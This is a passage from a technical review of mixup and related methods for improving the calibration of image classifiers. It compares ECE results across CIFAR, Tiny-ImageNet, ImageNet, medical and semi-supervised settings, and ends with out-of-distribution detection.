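where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The scale $s$ is 4 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. An image whose features match the average cat exactly, with $\lambda_E = 1$, is then labelled 88% cat at $s=4$ and only 76% cat at $s=2.3$. In effect, $s$ controls confidence: larger values made the network more overconfident and smaller ones more underconfident. Luo and colleagues chose it on validation images, so CSM's low ECE without temperature scaling already includes a similar kind of fitting.

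Real images keep their one-hot labels and cross-entropy loss, but generated images use the squared difference between the prediction and the soft label. Squared error was chosen because it compromises more evenly than cross-entropy when similar images have different labels. Suppose two similar images are labelled 90% and 60% cat, but the network can only make its predictions differ by 10 points. Squared error is lowest at predictions of 80% and 70%, each 10 points from its label. Cross-entropy is lowest at about 81.5% and 71.5%, which puts the prediction for the more certain label slightly closer to its target.

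That is a small shift, but the choice of loss made a clear difference with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

| Extra images | Loss on them | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel blends | Cross-entropy | 78.5% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| Pixel blends | Squared error | 78.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Generated, CLIP-based labels | Cross-entropy | 78.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Generated, CLIP-based labels | Squared error | 78.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
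| Generated, requested labels | Squared error | 78.9% | 5.2% | 3.3% |

Most of the fall in ECE, from 8.7% to 2.5%, occurred without generated images. The first row has the same values as ordinary mixup in the experiments of Noh and colleagues, so part of that fall may come from CSM's separate loss on clean images. The new labels also matter, since ECE was 5.2% with the requested labels.

With ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100, CSM reached 79.2% accuracy and an ECE of 1.5%. It was the best calibrated method in the comparison before temperature scaling, but RankMixup had a lower ECE afterwards, 1.1%. The comparison favours CSM, because the other methods had no access to CLIP or an image generator. The CIFAR-10 results may contain a copying error, because ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 have the same ECE, 0.54%, and the same value on a second calibration measure.

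### Side by side on ResNet-101

Bouniot and colleagues trained ResNet-101 with all of these methods except CSM and averaged the results over repeated runs. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE before and after temperature scaling. The last two rows show their own methods, and the final one uses distance-based blends in RegMixup's second loss term.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
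|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.97%, 4.30 → 0.58% | 74.27%, 14.33 → 1.82% | 65.70%, 4.03 → 1.62% |
| Input mixup | 94.78%, 2.20 → 1.47% | 77.50%, 5.77 → 2.58% | 67.80%, 5.49 → 1.93% |
| Manifold Mixup | 94.75%, 2.13 → 1.57% | 77.76%, 5.34 → 3.07% | 68.57%, 6.56 → 2.11% |
| RegMixup | 95.89%, 1.64 → 1.27% | 78.85%, 6.72 → 2.66% | 69.76%, 10.19 → 0.84% |
| RankMixup | 94.42%, 2.87 → 0.70% | 77.27%, 11.69 → 2.12% | 65.40%, 13.85 → 1.48% |
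| Decoupled training | 95.27%, 2.30 → 0.93% | 77.23%, 9.55 → 2.39% | 68.03%, 7.86 → 1.52% |
| Distance-based weights | 95.04%, 2.20 → 0.47% | 78.20%, 2.23 → 1.11% | 67.60%, 3.04 → 1.06% |
| RegMixup with distance-based weights | 96.02%, 2.36 → 0.93% | 79.57%, 4.32 → 1.54% | 69.11%, 7.19 → 1.06% |

Temperature scaling changes how the methods rank by ECE. On Tiny-ImageNet, it moved RegMixup from the second-highest ECE to the lowest, and on CIFAR-10 it moved ordinary training from the highest to the second lowest. The ranking also depends on the dataset. Before scaling, RegMixup had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10 but a higher ECE than input mixup on the other two datasets.

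In the table, only distance-based weights give a lower ECE than ordinary training on all three datasets, both before and after scaling. The gains after scaling are 0.1 to 0.7 points, and values near 1% are hard to tell apart with binned ECE. RegMixup is better for accuracy, beating input mixup by 1.1 to 2 points.

The differences are smaller on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, input mixup had an ECE of 1.8%, compared with 1.5% for distance-based weights, 1.8% for decoupled training, 2.1% for RankMixup and 2.6% for RegMixup. RegMixup was again the most accurate, at 77.8% against 76.6% for input mixup.

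### Why the studies name different winners

Noh and colleagues had already compared three of these methods on ResNet-101. Their results for CIFAR-100 look quite different:

| Training | Noh and colleagues | Bouniot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input mixup | 78.74%, 8.92 → 3.69% | 77.50%, 5.77 → 2.58% |
| RegMixup | 76.93%, 4.20 → 1.36% | 78.85%, 6.72 → 2.66% |
| RankMixup | 76.46%, 3.49 → 1.10% | 77.27%, 11.69 → 2.12% |

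RankMixup had the lowest ECE of the three methods in its developers' experiments. In the rerun by Bouniot and colleagues, it had the highest ECE before scaling, even though they used the official code and the recommended settings. Input mixup was the most accurate in one study and RegMixup in the other.

Differences in training may be partly responsible. Bouniot and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001, while Luo and colleagues, who followed Noh's training procedure, used 0.0005. Weaker weight decay tends to increase overconfidence, which would hurt a method that trains on clean images with one-hot labels more than one that uses soft labels. Neither study tested this explanation. Chance also plays a part, since RankMixup's ECE on Tiny-ImageNet had a standard deviation of 9.6 points across runs.

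Each team also tuned its own method more carefully than the methods it compared against. Bouniot and colleagues chose $\tau_{\text{std}}$ by cross-validation on the CIFAR datasets but used published settings for the other methods, including α = 0.2 for both input mixup and Manifold Mixup. Noh and colleagues chose their margin, α and number of blends on validation images. Luo and colleagues chose $s$ the same way and copied many of the results for competing methods from Noh's study. A method's advantage in its own paper may therefore partly reflect better tuning.

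### What each method costs

Bouniot and colleagues also timed one pass through the training data with ResNet-50:

| Training | Batches in memory | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input mixup | 1 | 17 s | 125 s | α |
| Distance-based weights | 1 | 28 s | 189 s | τ_max, τ_std |
| RegMixup | 2 | 32 s | 240 s | α, weight of the second loss |
| Decoupled training | 2 | 46 s | 305 s | α, minimum gap between weights |
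| RankMixup | 4 | 78 s | 540 s | α, loss weight, number of blends |

Distance-based weights require an extra pass through the network to compute the features, but no extra images in memory. CSM generates its images before training starts, which took less than four hours on one graphics card for each CIFAR dataset and less than eight for Tiny-ImageNet. Training then uses two generated images for every real one on CIFAR, and one for every real one on Tiny-ImageNet. CSM also requires a suitable diffusion model, which may not exist for a specialised dataset such as medical scans.

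RankMixup takes more than four times as long per pass as input mixup. In the ResNet-101 comparison, it also had a higher ECE than ordinary training on both CIFAR datasets when each method used a fitted temperature.

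## How the gains change with the number of labelled images

Most of the comparisons so far used every label in the dataset (50,000 for CIFAR). In practice, labels can be far scarcer, for instance when only a specialist can read the images. A network memorises a small training set more easily than a large one, so with fewer labels it should become more overconfident, and there should be more for mixup to correct. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for a simple linear classifier.

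### A classifier with p parameters and n examples

In their model, each example $x$ is a list of $p$ numbers, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The examples of each class form a round Gaussian cloud:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The classifier estimates the unknown centre $\theta^*$ with an average over $n$ training examples, $\hat\theta = \frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$. It then gives class $+1$ the probability

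$$p_{+1}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\hat\theta^{\top}x/\sigma^2}}$$

This probability would be exactly right if $\hat\theta$ equalled $\theta^*$. But the estimate contains noise in each of its $p$ directions. Take $\sigma = 1$ and write $v$ for the score $\hat\theta^{\top}x$. Among all examples with score $v$, the true share of class $+1$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\rho v}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\hat\theta^{\top}\theta^*}{\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2} \approx \frac{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 + p/n}$$

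The noise adds about $p/n$ to the squared length of $\hat\theta$ without bringing its direction any closer to that of $\theta^*$. The scores are therefore too large, $\rho$ is below 1, and the classifier is overconfident.

Mixup replaces the examples and labels in the average with blends. A blend's features times its label produce four terms. Two of them pair an example with its own label, and the other two pair one example with the other's label and nearly average out to zero. This leaves

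$$\hat\theta_{\text{mix}} \approx (1-t)\,\hat\theta, \qquad t = \mathbb{E}\bigl[2\lambda(1-\lambda)\bigr] = \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1}$$

Mixup thus shrinks the weight vector, by a third at α = 1 and by almost half for very large α. The classifier is calibrated when $1-t$ equals $\rho$. Three theorems follow:

- If $p/n$ lies between two positive constants and $\lVert\theta^*\rVert$ is bounded, some choice of the Beta distribution gives mixup a lower ECE than ordinary training, with high probability for large $p$ and $n$.
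- If $p/n$ approaches zero, mixup with any fixed Beta distribution has the higher ECE. The ordinary classifier is already calibrated, and shrinking its weights makes it underconfident.
- If $\lVert\theta^*\rVert$ is large enough, introducing a very small amount of blending lowers ECE, and the initial rate of decrease grows with $p/n$.

An invented example with $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 = 2$ and α = 1 shows the sizes involved. The values come from numerical integration, for large $p$ and $n$:

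| p/n | Accuracy | Confidence, without → with mixup | ECE, without → with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% → 87.9% | 0% → 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 89.7% | 91.8% → 87.6% | 2.1% → 2.1% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 91.7% → 87.6% | 4.1% → 0% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 91.7% → 87.7% | 7.5% → 3.6% |
| 4 | 79.3% | 92.1% → 88.4% | 12.8% → 9.1% |

Without mixup, confidence stays near 92% while accuracy falls, so the classifier gets steadily more overconfident as examples become scarcer. Mixup lowers confidence by about 4 points in every row, which worsens calibration in the first row and improves it in the last three. The benefit stops growing after $p/n = 1$ because α = 1 always shrinks the weights by a third. The third theorem doesn't apply here, since it requires classes that are further apart.

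Accuracy is the same with and without mixup because shrinking all the weights by the same factor never changes the sign of the score. In this model, mixup is equivalent to temperature scaling with $T = 1/(1-t)$, which is 1.5 at α = 1. A temperature fitted on held-out data would do at least as well at every value of $p/n$.

### From the theory to a label budget

For a network of fixed size, halving the number of labelled images doubles $p/n$. The theory therefore predicts that mixup helps calibration most when labels are few, and may hurt it when they are plentiful.

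A ResNet may not follow this prediction. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so $p/n$ is about 220 even with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. At that ratio it should always be very overconfident, yet mixup with α = 1 made it underconfident on the full dataset. The number of weights is evidently a poor measure of how freely a trained ResNet can fit its images, and nobody knows which number should replace it.

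The theory does not account for how mixup also changes which answers a ResNet gives. A ResNet must also learn its features from the same scarce labels. Zhang and colleagues extend their first theorem to data that a nonlinear function produces from Gaussian variables, but they assume that a nearly perfect inverse of this function is already available.

Their own experiments varied $p$ instead of $n$. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with α = 1. In one series they varied the width of 8 hidden layers from 10 to 3,000 units each, and in another they fixed the width and varied the number of hidden layers from 1 to 24. Mixup lowered ECE in the larger networks and sometimes raised it in the small ones, as the theory predicts. Test loss showed a similar tendency. These experiments don't directly test the prediction about labels, because widening a network is different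 from training the same network on fewer images.

### Training on 1,000 images

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, did train on very small sets. They gave ResNet-18 only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 100 per class, and averaged the results over 30 networks:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 49.9% | 23.4% | 1.77 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 63.7% | 20.7% | 1.51 |
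| Ordinary augmentation and mixup | 66.5% | 7.0% | 1.03 |

Ordinary augmentation raised accuracy by 14 points but hardly changed ECE. Mixup added under 3 points of accuracy and cut ECE by two thirds. The standard deviation between networks was at most 1 point for both measures, so these differences are too large to be due to chance.

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained the same design on all 50,000 images. Their result at α = 1, apparently the strength that Rahaman and Thiery used as well, gives the other end of the range:

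| Labelled images | Accuracy, without → with mixup | ECE, without → with mixup |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.7% → 66.5% | 20.7% → 7.0% |
| 50,000 | 95.1% → 96.0% | 2.3% → 10% |

As the theory predicts, mixup made calibration much better with 1,000 images and much worse with 50,000. The accuracy gain was larger in percentage points with 1,000 images, but mixup removed only 8% of the errors there, against 19% with the full dataset.

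Results from two teams, each using a different number of labelled images, are weak evidence for a trend, because the training recipes also differed. A proper test would train the same ResNet with the same recipe on labelled sets of five or six sizes, with and without mixup, and tune α separately for each size.

Rahaman and Thiery varied α on four small datasets: 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and Imagewoof (ten dog breeds from ImageNet), and 5,000 each from CIFAR-100 and a collection of retinal scans. Most measures kept improving up to α = 1, but on the two CIFAR sets ECE rose slightly at the highest values of α as the networks became underconfident. With full datasets, the best α for calibration was usually between 0.1 and 0.4. The best α therefore seems to rise as labels become scarcer. This fits the theory, in which a larger $p/n$ calls for more shrinkage.

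α = 1 isn't always right when there are few labelled images, though. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, a ResNet-34 with mixup reached 78.7% accuracy with 1,000 labelled images but had an ECE of 14.5%, twice that on CIFAR-10 with the same number of images per class. Averaging several of these networks raised ECE to 18.2%, which suggests underconfidence. The right α probably depends as much on the difficulty of the images as on their number.

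For networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Rahaman and Thiery also sorted the test images by their distance from the nearest training image, using features that a separate network had learned without labels. Overconfidence increased with distance at every α they tried. Mixup lowered confidence overall, but it didn't reduce confidence enough as test images became less like the training images.

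### Accuracy on small medical collections

Medical collections are a natural place to look for an effect of dataset size. Abhishek, Brown and Hamarneh (2024), in *Multi-sample ζ-mixup*, compared ordinary training, mixup and their own variant, which blends a whole batch at once, on collections of 170 to 236,386 images. They measured accuracy but not calibration. The table shows some of the results for ordinary training and mixup. For the first three collections, the values are ResNet-18's balanced accuracy, which gives every class the same weight:

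| Collection | Images | Accuracy, without → with mixup |
|---|---|---|
| MED-NODE (skin) | 170 | 75.0% → 80.4% |
| ISIC 2016 (skin) | 1,279 | 70.4% → 71.8% |
| ISIC 2018 (skin) | 10,015 | 84.3% → 84.0% |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 780 | 85.9% → 76.2% |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 5,856 | 80.3% → 75.4% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 17,092 | 92.9% → 94.4% |
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | 107,180 | 84.4% → 77.5% |
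| TissueMNIST (kidney cells) | 236,386 | 62.7% → 63.2% |

Mixup raised balanced accuracy in 19 of 20 comparisons on skin images, across ten collections and two ResNets. On the ten MedMNIST collections, which include those in the last five rows of the table, it raised accuracy on five and lowered it on the other five. Neither the gains nor the losses vary consistently with the number of images.

The largest gain on skin images, on MED-NODE, is also less impressive than it looks, because the plain share of correct answers was 79.4% both with and without mixup. That figure is consistent with 27 correct answers on 34 test images, a fifth of the collection. Mixup therefore seems to have moved errors from one class to the other without reducing their number. On BreastMNIST, accuracy fell by almost 10 points while the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores rank the two classes,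 rose from 0.897 to 0.914. The network may have separated the classes slightly better but put the boundary between them in the wrong place.

These datasets differ in image content as well as size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of labelled images. The comparison does show that mixup's accuracy gain on CIFAR doesn't reliably extend to small medical datasets.

### How pseudo-labels feed overconfidence

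People who have few labelled images often have many unlabelled ones. *Semi-supervised* methods train on both kinds, usually by using the network's own predictions, called *pseudo-labels*, in place of the missing labels.

Suppose a network assigns a photograph a 60% probability of showing a cat and a 40% probability of showing a dog. A one-hot pseudo-label changes the cat's probability to 100%. The slope of the loss with respect to the cat's logit is then $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$, so the next training step raises that logit. If the photograph actually shows a dog, the network becomes more confident in a mistake, which makes the same pseudo-label more likely next time. This loop is usually called *confirmation bias*.

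FixMatch, a widely used method, tries to limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels with a confidence threshold. The network classifies a lightly altered copy of each unlabelled image, and FixMatch keeps the prediction as a pseudo-label only if its confidence is above the threshold. It then trains the network to predict that label on a heavily distorted copy of the same image. FlexMatch adapts the threshold to each class, and SoftMatch gives uncertain pseudo-labels less weight instead of discarding them.

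A confidence threshold only works if high confidence means high accuracy. *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) found that leading methods based on pseudo-labels are poorly calibrated and links this to large logits. In *CalibrateMix*, Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report that on CIFAR-100, predictions that FixMatch and FlexMatch made with over 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. Late in training, more than 13% of the pseudo-labels in use were still wrong.

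When a network trains on its own predicted labels, it can reinforce its mistakes. Mixup can weaken this loop because it makes individual labels harder to memorise. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained a 13-layer network with soft pseudo-labels. With 4,000 labelled images, mixup cut the error from 11.4% to 7.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.5% to 41.8% on CIFAR-100. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, the error with mixup was still 32.1%. With so few labels, a random batch of 100 images contains one true label on average, so the network learns almost entirely from its own predictions. Arazo and colleagues therefore put a minimum number of labelled images into every batch. They did not measure calibration.

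### Pseudo-labels in the Gaussian model

Zhang and colleagues also analyse calibration with pseudo-labels. Their linear classifier learns from $n_l$ labelled examples, labels $n_u$ unlabelled ones, and then recomputes the average $\hat\theta$ over both groups. They prove that pseudo-labels can lower ECE when true labels are scarce, because the extra examples average out the noise in $\hat\theta$. When true labels are plentiful, pseudo-labels raise ECE.

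A one-dimensional case shows where the harm comes from. Put the class centres at $+1$ and $-1$ with $\sigma = 1$, and suppose the first classifier has already found the best boundary, at zero. It labels every example above zero as $+1$ and every example below zero as $-1$, so the product of label and example is never negative. The average of this product is $\mathbb{E}|x| = 1.17$, while the true centre is at 1. If unlabelled examples dominate, the final weight and every logit are therefore about 17% too large. The classifier is more confident than it should be because the pseudo-labelled classes don't overlap, while the true classes do.

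With a suitable Beta distribution, mixup in the last step lowers ECE again because it shrinks the inflated weights.

The experiments used an 18-layer ResNet and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters. The network learned from a random half of the labels for the first half of training. It then predicted the other labels and trained with these pseudo-labels to the end. Pseudo-labels alone lowered ECE on two datasets and raised it on the other two. Adding mixup at α = 1 in the final stage lowered ECE in both cases.

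However, half of CIFAR-10 is 25,000 labelled images. With that many labels, most pseudo-labels are likely to be correct, so the experiment provides little evidence about training with only a few hundred.

### Why random blends of pseudo-labels can fail

Mixing two images also mixes their labels, so an error in either label carries over to the blend. In the experiments of Rahman and colleagues, each batch contains seven unlabelled images for every labelled one. If images are paired at random from the whole batch, about 77% of pairs consist of two pseudo-labelled images. With 13% of pseudo-labels wrong, roughly 21% of all blends contain at least one wrong label. If every pair instead combines a true label with a pseudo-label, the share falls to 13%, and no blend has two wrong labels.

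Strong mixup made randomly assigned wrong labels harder to memorise in the first mixup experiments. But wrong pseudo-labels follow a pattern. A network that mistakes fluffy dogs for cats gives nearly all of them the same wrong label, and blending these images with others doesn't remove the pattern. A 70:30 blend of a truck and a fluffy dog is labelled "70% truck, 30% cat", which still teaches the network to mistake the dog for a cat, though more weakly.

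Mixup can also reduce the number of pseudo-labels the network trains on. Han, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *RegMixMatch*, found that adding mixup to FixMatch left fewer predictions confident enough to pass the pseudo-label threshold and lowered test accuracy. Underconfidence here changes which images the network learns from, which doesn't happen in supervised learning because the labels are fixed.

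In response, Han and colleagues keep training on unblended images, as RegMixup does, and blend two pseudo-labelled images at random only if both pass an even stricter threshold. They also blend each low-confidence image, which FixMatch would discard, with a confident image of the same predicted class. During FixMatch training, the true class of an unlabelled image was among the network's top two predictions more often than an accepted pseudo-label was correct. A soft label that covers several plausible classes therefore still holds useful information.

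### Pairing easy images with hard ones

CalibrateMix controls the pairs in a different way:

1. For every image, track the margin, which is the logit of its label or pseudo-label minus the largest other logit, averaged over training so far.
2. Split the labelled images in each batch at their median margin into easy and hard ones, and do the same with the pseudo-labelled images.
3. Blend each easy labelled image with a hard pseudo-labelled one, and each hard labelled image with an easy pseudo-labelled one. Pick the partner at random from the 5% of candidates that look least similar to the network.
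4. Add the loss on these blends to the usual losses on labelled and unlabelled images.

Every blend therefore contains one image with a true label and one that is easy for the network to classify. The averaged margin should be a steadier guide than the network's current confidence. For pseudo-labelled images, the formula for this average gives the latest margin a weight of $0.997/(1+t)$ at step $t$. This is almost exactly a plain average over all steps, although Rahman and colleagues intend it to favour recent ones.

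CalibrateMix doesn't require the pseudo-labels in its blends to meet FixMatch's confidence threshold. It can therefore use images that FixMatch ignores, but many of the hard ones must have wrong pseudo-labels.

### Budgets from 4 labels per class upward

Rahman and colleagues tested several budgets, with three runs each. This makes their results the closest thing here to a sweep over label budgets, although the unlabelled images are present throughout. The network for CIFAR-100 was WideResNet-28-8. Their random mixup draws both partners from the combined pool of labelled and unlabelled images. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE:

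| Method, labels per class | Without mixup | Random mixup | CalibrateMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, 4 | 55.6%, 35.9% | 49.5%, 38.1% | 56.0%, 35.4% |
| FixMatch, 25 | 70.1%, 21.2% | 72.8%, 14.8% | 71.7%, 12.7% |
| FixMatch, 100 | 77.1%, 15.7% | 79.2%, 8.7% | 77.7%, 8.7% |
| SoftMatch, 4 | 62.9%, 26.4% | 59.8%, 26.7% | 63.3%, 23.1% |
| SoftMatch, 25 | 73.2%, 19.6% | 74.6%, 14.1% | 73.1%, 13.9% |
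| SoftMatch, 100 | 77.9%, 15.3% | 78.4%, 11.6% | 77.8%, 11.9% |

With all 500 labels per class and no pseudo-labels, accuracy was 80.6% and ECE 6.8%. CalibrateMix changed these to 81.0% and 4.7%.

Overconfidence is greatest with the fewest labels, but mixup reduces it least there. With FixMatch, CalibrateMix reduced ECE by 8.5 points at 25 labels per class and by half a point at 4. Random mixup clearly lowered accuracy at 4 labels per class but raised it at 25 and 100, where it was more accurate than CalibrateMix.

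Average confidence helps to explain this. If FixMatch was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was between 91% and 93% at all three budgets, while its accuracy ranged from 56% to 77%. On the same assumption, random mixup lowered confidence by 4 to 5 points at each budget. In the Gaussian example, too, confidence barely depended on the number of examples. At 25 and 100 labels per class, random mixup also improved accuracy, and both changes narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. At 4 labels per class, accuracy fell by 6 points, which cancelled the benefit of lower confidence.

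The theory of Zhang and colleagues for labelled data therefore doesn't apply directly here. In the theory, a small budget means few examples with correct labels. Here the network always trains on all 50,000 images, and a smaller budget means that more of them have wrong labels, which shrinking the weights does not correct.

Choosing which images to mix mattered most when labels were fewest. At 100 labels per class, the ECE of CalibrateMix and random mixup differed by 0.3 points or less. An experiment with SoftMatch at 4 labels per class suggests that the benefit comes from mixing labelled images only with pseudo-labelled ones. Allowing other pairs raised ECE from 23.1% to 30.6% and lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 58.5%. Choosing dissimilar partners made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 but helped on STL-10.

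The same experiment shows that a model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. When such pairs were allowed from the start, without a warm-up phase, ECE was 16.5%, the lowest of all the variants, but accuracy was only 13%.

### Easier datasets, label smoothing and ImageNet

FixMatch was much less overconfident on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. CalibrateMix lowered its ECE from 5.4% to 3.2% at 4 labels per class, from 2.9% to 2.0% at 25 and from 2.7% to 1.3% at 400, and accuracy hardly changed. Random mixup raised the classification error from 4.9% to 6.9% at 25 labels per class, so the accuracy gain it gave on CIFAR-100 with that many labels did not carry over to CIFAR-10.

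With SoftMatch on CIFAR-100, label smoothing reduced ECE to 7.9% at 25 labels per class and 6.1% at 100, far below CalibrateMix's ECE, with about the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it raised ECE from 3.0% to 6.8% at 25 labels per class. That is higher than the 5.2% error rate, so part of the ECE must be underconfidence. CalibrateMix has a milder effect, which makes it safer on easy datasets but less effective on hard ones.

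The FlexMatch results on small datasets are harder to interpret. At 25 labels per class on CIFAR-100, FlexMatch had an ECE of 29.5% and an error rate of 27.7%. Rahman and colleagues describe FlexMatch as overconfident, but overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above the error rate. The same problem occurs on SVHN and STL-10.

For ImageNet, they trained ResNet-50 with labels for 10% of the images, or roughly 128 per class:

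| Method | Accuracy, without → with CalibrateMix | ECE, without → with CalibrateMix |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 56.5% → 56.4% | 9.44% → 8.45% |
| FlexMatch | 57.1% → 57.0% | 10.45% → 9.76% |
| SoftMatch | 60.0% → 60.1% | 9.88% → 7.56% |
| All labels, no pseudo-labels | 78.9% → 78.1% | 6.55% → 5.76% |

ECE fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points with a tenth of the labels and by 0.8 points with all of them. Accuracy barely changed in the first three rows and dropped slightly in the last. The calibration gain is consistent but small, and most of the overconfidence remains. The pattern was similar on WebVision, a collection of web images, where ECE fell from 12.5% to 10.4% for FixMatch.

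These experiments give stronger evidence that mixup lowers raw ECE than that it raises accuracy. Mixup reduced a large calibration error at most label budgets, and the clearest exception was at 4 labels per class. It raised accuracy for some combinations of dataset and budget and lowered it for others.

### Small budgets after temperature scaling

Temperature scaling needs held-out labels. Studies on CIFAR usually set aside 5,000 images, more than twelve times the total of 400 labels in the smallest CIFAR-100 experiment.

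Rahaman and Thiery trained on 950 CIFAR-10 images, fitted a temperature for each network on only 50 others, and averaged the predictions of 30 networks. This almost erased the differences between the mixup strengths they tried. The Gaussian model suggests this would happen, since mixup and temperature scaling have the same effect in that model.

Averaging the predictions of these networks made the ensemble underconfident, as it does with larger training sets. Networks trained on few images probably disagree more, and Rahaman and Thiery show for two classes that averaging lowers confidence more when the networks disagree more. They therefore average first and then fit one temperature to the result. On the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, this reduced the ensemble's ECE from 13.9% to 3.3%. These temperature-scaled ensembles did better with mixup than without it on the measures Rahaman and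 Thiery plotted, so mixup can still be worth using for its accuracy.

A temperature fitted on only 50 images is imprecise. For a network that is right two thirds of the time, the standard error of accuracy measured on 50 images is almost 7 points. When Rahaman and Thiery repeated the fit with 100 different sets of 50, the ensemble's ECE had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Holding out these images also lowered the ensemble's accuracy by about 0.7 points. Fitting the temperature on the training images instead, with or without blending them, did not work.

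After temperature scaling, ordinary training on full datasets usually had a slightly lower ECE than mixup. The CalibrateMix experiments report no scaled values. It is therefore still unclear whether mixup improves calibration with few labelled images beyond what a fitted temperature would achieve, though the one direct test, on 1,000 images, suggests that it adds little.

Mixup's practical advantage is that it uses every label for training. But someone still has to choose α, and a poor choice can lead to a large calibration error, such as the ECE of 14.5% on Imagenette. Detecting that error requires held-out labels.

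## Confidence on unfamiliar, distorted and attacked images

The tests so far used images of the same kind as the training images. In practice, a classifier also receives images of objects outside its classes, blurred or tilted images, and sometimes images altered to fool it. Mixup trains the classifier only on blends of training images, so it may not lower confidence appropriately on these other inputs.

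Images from unseen classes are called *out-of-distribution*. A network trained only to classify animals and vehicles cannot label a house number correctly, so comparing its confidence with its accuracy on such images is of little use. Researchers instead test whether the network is more confident on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. The usual score is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. A score of 50% is chance level and 100% is perfect. Many studies use low entropy instead of high confidence as the sign of a familiar image.

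AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In this invented example, four networks each classify three familiar and three unfamiliar images:

| Network | Confidence, familiar images | Confidence, unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99%, 97%, 92% | 95%, 90%, 80% | 89% |
| Lower everywhere | 79%, 77%, 72% | 75%, 70%, 60% | 89% |
| Lower everywhere and closer together | 80%, 74%, 66% | 72%, 70%, 63% | 78% |
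| Lower on unfamiliar images only | 99%, 97%, 92% | 75%, 70%, 60% | 100% |

The last three networks have the same average confidence on unfamiliar images, 68%, but only the last one is better than the ordinary network at recognising them as unfamiliar. Low confidence on unfamiliar images is therefore useful only if confidence on familiar images stays high.

### An encouraging early test

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16 on STL-10 and then showed it ImageNet classes it had never seen. They also tried Gaussian noise, random pixels with the same mean and variance as the training images. The AUROC values were:

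| Method | Unseen ImageNet classes | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.57% | 73.28% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 83.28% | 95.93% |
| Dropout at test time, 10 passes averaged | 78.93% | 70.57% |
| Temperature scaling | 56.2% | 54.2% |

Mixup helped a lot with noise but added less than 3 points with real photographs. The temperature-scaling row, where AUROC falls from 81% to 56%, is hard to believe. Thulasidasan and colleagues explain the fall by saying that scaling lowers confidence on both kinds of images, but this alone doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on how the images rank by confidence. Scaling never changes that ranking when there are two classes. It can with ten, but the fall still seems too large.

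They also added a random pattern to images in growing amounts. Every mixup blend lies between training images, so this test goes outside the region that mixup covers. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first, then rose again as the images moved further from the training set. With temperature scaling, confidence dropped sharply even when the image was still largely intact. The mixup network's confidence fell gradually, along with its accuracy. At a large distance, it was right about 25% of the time, while the ordinary network was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

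These results come from one network without skip connections, trained on one dataset. Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were limited.

### Worse detection on residual networks

Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, found that mixup usually makes unseen classes harder to detect. They trained WideResNet-28-10 and ResNet-50 with five random seeds each and chose α for accuracy, which gave 0.3 for mixup on both CIFAR datasets. The three AUROC values in each cell are for ordinary training, mixup and RegMixup, which also trains on unblended images:

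| Network, training set | Images from the other CIFAR set | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.6 / 83.2 / 89.6% | 96.0 / 87.5 / 96.7% | 86.4 / 84.0 / 90.2% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 88.6 / 84.2 / 89.6% | 93.2 / 89.4 / 95.4% | 87.8 / 84.9 / 90.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.1 / 78.4 / 81.3% | 79.7 / 78.7 / 89.3% | 81.0 / 80.6 / 83.1% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.3 / 77.0 / 79.4% | 82.5 / 76.9 / 88.7% | 79.9 / 80.1 / 82.6% |

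Mixup lowered AUROC in 11 of the 12 cases, and RegMixup raised it in all 12. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all three methods had an AUROC between 55.5% and 57.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

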